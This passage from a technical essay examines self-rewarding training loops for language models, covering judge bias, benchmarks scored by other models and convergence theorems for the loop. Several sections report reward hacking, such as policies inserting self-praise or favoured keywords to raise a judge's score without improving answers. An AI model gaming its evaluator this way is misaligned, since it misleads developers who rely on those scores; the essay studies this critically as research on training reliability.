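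GPT-3.5's ratings and the human ratings began at about the same level. GPT-3.5 then rated the rewritten essays much higher than people did, and the human ratings fell in the last versions. Only for grammar and punctuation did both sets of ratings keep rising. The model's parameters never changed, so the conversation alone must have led the author and judge to misread the criteria in the same way.

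The gap between the judge's ratings and people's ratings depended heavily on the author and judge sharing a conversation. A copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave ratings close to the human ones. When the author and judge could see different amounts of the history, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 also inflated its ratings less, and people's ratings of its later essays went up.

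This is partly reassuring for preference training, because a judge in a self-rewarding loop normally sees each answer without a history of earlier feedback. But if the policy and judge are the same model, training can have the same effect as that history. The model's parameters retain what it learned in earlier rounds, and this can't be left out of the judge's input as a written history can.

### Bringing in outside information

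A loop can correct a shared error only if something outside it supplies the missing information. Fresh human labels are the most general source, because people can judge prompts that have no answer key. Wolf and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons per round, which would cost about $1,000 at the price Lambert gives. That is affordable, although people would judge less consistently than the study's gold model, which was perfectly consistent. The comparisons should also include the current policy's answers, since those reflect any judge errors the policy has recently learned to exploit.

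A small set of labels can give developers false confidence if they tune the judge on it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of a small sample. On the full set, it matched only 51.9%. The judge also gave weight to certain keywords, and the optimization loop came to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them.

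Tasks with checkable answers provide outside information more easily. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, giving the evaluator the true answers to 10% of the prompts prevented the late collapse, and even 1% was enough. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent. The model learned to insert praise for its own predictions, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions more accurate. The paper based part of the reward on fixed rules, so praise earned nothing wherever a program could check the prediction.

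Another option is to make the judge solve the problem before it compares answers. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%. Using these verdicts as the training reward also prevented the inflation. This works only if the judge can solve problems that the policy gets wrong. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of them, because the policy's restricted format had hidden much of the model's ability. The basil question has many good answers, so it is unclear what a judge should commit to in advance.

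Moonshot AI tried to extend the benefit of checkable tasks to open-ended ones when it trained Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025. For tasks such as creative writing, the model acted as its own critic and compared pairs of its outputs using written criteria. Moonshot also kept retraining the critic on the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions. It wanted the critic to stay accurate as the policy changed and to apply what it learned from those problems to more subjective judgements.

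The developers also told the critic to reject answers that opened by praising the user or explaining why they were good, since both habits could raise a score without improving the answer. The criteria penalised disclaimers too, and the developers warned that this might make the model sound too certain. Retraining on mathematics would do little to correct that, because checkable tasks correct a bias only if it also affects the answers to those tasks. A critic can become excellent at spotting wrong solutions and still overrate a confident tone.

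If no outside information is available, developers can at least stop the judge from changing. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question before training and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. Policies trained on these labels did almost as well on average as those trained with the real answer key. They refused to answer only 9% to 11% of the questions about former capitals they had known, compared with 82% to 98% for policies trained with a strict judge. However, the labels still contained the original model's confident mistakes. One of the six combinations of model and question set did noticeably worse because the model was overconfident, and finding the right threshold required some real answers.

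### When a language model also scores the benchmark

Many reported gains from self-generated pairs come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where another language model picks the winner. If this evaluator shares a bias with the training judge, it will count some exploitation of that bias as progress. In the invented length example, a growing bias increased length by 1.4 units over three rounds. An evaluator that overvalued length by 0.2 per unit would record a gain of about 0.3 even if quality hadn't changed.

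Zhou's figures allow an estimate of this effect for real models. If Gemma-3-12B had been the benchmark, the policy's score would have risen from about 81% to 93%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it would have risen from about 54% to 58%. The true score fell by one point. An evaluator from another developer can reduce the false gain, as Llama did here, but won't always do so.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave training judges a bias, such as a liking for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. Policies that learned to exploit these biases did worse on tests of the skills they were supposed to be learning, but some lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark. A stable score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a policy hasn't been exploiting its judge.

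Length-controlled win rates correct for the best-known shared bias, a preference for longer answers, but not for overconfidence, familiar style or convincing mistakes. Human ratings and answer keys are safer evidence, so CREAM and online DPO with a strong separate judge are better supported than the original self-rewarding experiment, whose reported gains were measured mainly by a language model.

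## What does theory say the self-judging loop converges to?

A self-judging loop is easiest to analyse when the judge is as simple as possible. Suppose the policy doesn't read its answers at all, and the reward for each answer is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. Preference training aims for a policy that multiplies each answer's current probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With this reward, the result is

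$$\pi(y\mid x)\, e^{\log \pi(y\mid x)/\beta} = \pi(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round therefore raises every probability to a power and rescales the results to add up to one. When $\beta = 1$, the power is 2.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy gives three different answers.

| Rounds completed | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
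| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Canberra is correct, but the loop removes it because Sydney started ahead. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order and widens the gaps between them, so the odds of Sydney over Canberra go from 5:3 to 25:9 and then to 625:81. A smaller $\beta$ does this faster. At $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 11 instead of 2, and Sydney reaches 99.6% in one round.

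The arithmetic is the same as for lowering the temperature to 0.5, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

### The guarantee for many rounds

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop when the policy learns from a limited number of samples. In each round, the policy writes $n$ pairs of answers. Training then adjusts it so that, for each pair, $\beta$ times the difference between the answers' log-ratios matches the difference between their log-probabilities. Unlike the usual DPO loss, this keeps the size of the reward margin. There is also no label noise, because the reward can be calculated exactly.

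They measure how unsure the policy is of its favourite answers with a condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*$ is the policy's most probable answer to prompt $x$ after $t$ rounds, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. A policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt has a condition number of 1. In the Australian example, the number falls from 2 to 1.52 and then to 1.16. For long answers it can be enormous. If every token in a policy's favourite hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the condition number is about five billion.

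Fu and colleagues first prove that one round isn't always enough. For some difficult problems, whatever the algorithm, the trained policy gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less on at least roughly this share of prompts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. If the starting condition number $\kappa_0$ is about as large as $n$, a single round can't reliably make the policy confident. The proof constructs worst cases, so ordinary problems may be easier.

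One half is a natural threshold because of greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. If an answer has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must be the most probable at its step, so greedy decoding finds it. Below one half, greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the answer "Sydney" has a probability of 40%, and two longer answers that begin with "The" have 30% each. Greedy decoding starts with "The", which has a probability of 60%, and so misses "Sydney".

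The main theorem covers $T$ rounds and rests on three assumptions:

- **Realizability:** the network is able to represent the ideal policy that a round aims for.
- **Minimum confidence:** the policy always gives its favourite answer a probability of at least $c$, on every prompt and in every round, including before training.
- **Positive margin:** the log-probability of the favourite answer is always at least $\gamma$ higher than that of the runner-up.

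If $\beta$ is also no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, then the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, which in their view explains why it works.

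The result is weaker than it sounds, because an unlimited number of rounds can at best halve the bound that holds after one round. Since $c$ also applies before training, $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, so the term that fades is never larger than the one that stays. A poor starting model also lowers $c$, and more rounds don't remove that effect.

The condition on $\beta$ also makes the setting unusual. With 10,000 pairs per round, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.01, which raises the probabilities to the power of 101. One exact round would make Sydney more than $10^{22}$ times as probable as Canberra. The theorem therefore doesn't describe gradual improvement, and its rounds matter only because a policy trained on samples misses the exact target.

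The bound is of little practical use for long answers. If $\gamma\delta$ is about 1, $n$ has to exceed $1/c$ before the bound drops below 100%. That would take billions of pairs for the hundred-token answer. Yuan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 in their largest round. Fu and colleagues also analyze a simple linear model, and say that extending such guarantees to full transformers remains a major challenge.

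### Confident is not the same as correct

Even a much tighter bound would concern only confidence. The Australian example satisfies the assumptions about confidence and margin, with $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.51$, and a policy that always answers "Sydney" counts as a complete success, even though it removes the starting model's uncertainty by making its mistake permanent.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and instead make the model consistent with itself. But they also present the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, and their theorem doesn't support that. The loop amplifies what the model already favours, which improves accuracy only if the most probable answer tends to be right.

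That condition often holds, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) base an earlier explanation on it in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They observe that a model can't create new information by training on its own outputs, but may still contain knowledge that is hard to get out by sampling. Finding a model's most probable answer can require an impractically long search, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Training can use that calculation to make good answers come up more often, which they call sharpening.

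Suppose a policy gives its most probable answer half the time, and that answer is right on 70% of questions. On the other 30%, it gives the right answer with probability 0.3. A random sample is then right 44% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3$), and complete sharpening raises this to 70%. If the most probable answer is right on only 30% of questions and the other probabilities stay the same, sharpening lowers accuracy from 36% to 30%. Nothing inside the loop shows whether sharpening is raising or lowering accuracy.

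Huang and colleagues study a single round and prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to what Fu and colleagues call the condition number, because a method that learns by sampling can't easily promote an answer it almost never draws. The version of DPO they analyse, which draws two random answers per prompt, also needs a clear margin between the most probable answer and the runner-up. When two answers are almost equally probable, their rewards are almost equal, and the policy must learn a tiny difference precisely. Drawing many answers and imitating the most probable one avoids this problem, since even a tiny lead decides the choice once both answers appear.

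Their experiments show that a model's own probabilities can help select better answers. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and kept the most probable. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task they tested, but beat greedy decoding for only some. They then trained two small models to imitate the selected answers, in four combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose by 2% to 19% relative to greedy decoding, but these figures come from the best saved version in each run, so they overstate the typical gain.

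Selecting the most probable answer sometimes made results worse. One cause was a weak starting model, as in the case where the most probable answer is usually wrong. Another was a bias towards short answers, because every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. GPT-3.5 did worse on school mathematics because the selected answers left out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains. A judge that reads the answers and overrates long ones would instead push the policy towards longer answers, so whether answers get shorter or longer depends on the kind of self-reward.

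Later work on reinforcement learning without labels found the same dependence on the starting model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training on majority votes at first matched training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Every method tested that took its reward from the model itself followed this pattern, and success depended on whether the model's initial confidence matched correctness.

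The squaring example can't fully explain such a collapse because it treats each question separately. In a real network, questions share parameters, so sharpening the answer to one can change the answer to another. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this link and finds that a shift shared by many questions can grow until the policy collapses. Removing the shared direction from training prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The danger increased with the starting model's uncertainty and with the number of training questions, whereas in Fu and colleagues' bound, more samples always help. Shared parameters can also help, because sharpening can generalise across questions in a way that protects against collapse.

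### Convergence without correct labels

A loop that uses DPO's implicit reward favours the answer whose probability has risen most, which need not be the most probable one. Suppose supervised training changes the probabilities of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19. Sydney is still the most probable, but Canberra now has the highest implicit reward, so the loop would start by promoting the right answer. Which answer the loop promotes depends on the earlier training data.

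In their paper on CREAM, Wang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for this kind of loop, before adding their softened loss. The argument treats each round as two steps:

1. With the policy fixed, choose the label for each pair that gives the lower DPO loss. This always means choosing the answer that the policy's implicit reward already favours.
2. With the labels fixed, train the policy to minimise the loss.

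Neither step can raise the loss, and the loss can't fall below zero, so its value must settle down.

The theorem would still hold if every label were wrong. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.2 higher for the wrong answer. Labelling that answer as chosen gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.60$, compared with 0.80 for the correct label, so the loop picks the wrong label. If training then widens the gap to 2, the loss falls to 0.13.

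The proof also wrongly treats the pairs as fixed when it compares the loss between rounds. The loop samples new pairs from the new policy each round, so a policy could reach a low loss on one batch and a higher loss on the next. The argument therefore applies only to repeated labelling and training on a fixed set of answers. Even there, it shows that the loss converges but not that the policy does. The theorem is compatible with Wang and colleagues' own experiments, in which ordinary self-rewarding eventually made the models much less accurate.

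### When an outside preference picks the winners

The loop behaves differently when the preference comes from outside the policy and doesn't change. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They were motivated by image generators, whose users often see four pictures, keep their favourite and post it online, where it may end up in the next generator's training data.

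In one model of the process, the generator draws $K$ outputs, and a person or judge picks one according to a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for several options. The next generator trains only on the picks, learning to imitate them. In the limit of large $K$, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $t$ rounds, the result is the same as preference training from the original model with $\beta = 1/t$.

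Suppose a judge gives Canberra a score of 1 and the other two cities 0. With large $K$, Canberra's probability rises from 30% to 54%, 76% and then 90% over three rounds. When there are only two answers to pick from, it reaches 40% after the first round. An outside preference can reverse the policy's initial ranking, which the squaring loop cannot do.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least

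$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{e^{r_{\max}}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score that the original model can reach. Progress therefore depends on differences among the outputs. The average eventually reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero, at which point the judge has nothing left to choose between. This is a theoretical counterpart to the loss of variety in real training loops.

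The generator converges to the original model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs, so some variety can survive. If Sydney and Canberra shared the top score, they would keep their original ratio of 5:3 and only Melbourne would disappear. But outputs with even slightly lower scores eventually disappear, and the loop can't add outputs to which the original model gave zero probability.

Mixing in real data at every round prevents this collapse. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the picked outputs relative to the real data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ still stays above its starting level. If $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, they also prove a limit on how far the generator can drift from the real data:

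$$D_{\text{KL}} \le -\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With four outputs to pick from, the limit applies only if more than 75% of the training data is real. With two, more than half is enough. Samples from the original model can take the place of real data, in which case they hold the policy near its starting point, much as DPO's reference model does.

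In each round of experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the generator made 50,000 images, and an outside classifier's scores determined which 2,500 were kept. When the score was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator came to make almost only airplanes. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it saw, the class proportions still became more and more unequal, although the score was not intended to favor any class. The classifier was evidently more confident about some classes than others, and the loop amplified this judge bias. Mixing in real images kept the classes nearly balanced while the average score still rose.

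Real data is less protective when someone manipulates the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to defend a generator against deliberately misleading choices.

### Judges that read the answers

Of these results, Ferbach and colleagues' theorem applies most directly to a judge that reads and compares answers. The judge can be a person, a reward model or a prompted language model, as long as its preferences stay fixed and roughly follow the Bradley–Terry formula. However, the loop raises the judge's score, so if the judge overrates length, the answers will be long. The theorem also assumes that each new model imitates the judge's chosen answers almost perfectly. In practice, Yuan and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained a policy only to imitate its own high-scoring answers.

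The theorems about log-probability rewards don't apply to a judge that reads the answers. A policy that usually writes "Sydney" may choose Canberra when it sees both names, and training on that choice would raise Canberra's probability, which squaring would lower. Huang and colleagues' general definition of sharpening allows for a prompted judge, but their training guarantees use log-probabilities, and they didn't test a prompted judge. Fu and colleagues point out that self-rewarding experiments show early gains followed by a plateau, as their theory predicts. However, Yuan and colleagues' policy scored its answers by reading them, and shrinking differences between answers could produce the same plateau.

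The convergence proof for CREAM fails for a different reason when a judge chooses the labels by reading the answers. The proof requires the label with the lower loss, and such a judge may choose the other one.

None of these theorems covers a judge that both reads the answers and changes with the policy, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. If that judge prefers Canberra to Sydney 70% of the time, training makes Canberra more likely. If training on other questions then lowers that figure to 45%, the loop starts to make Sydney more likely instead, and the proofs don't rule out this reversal.
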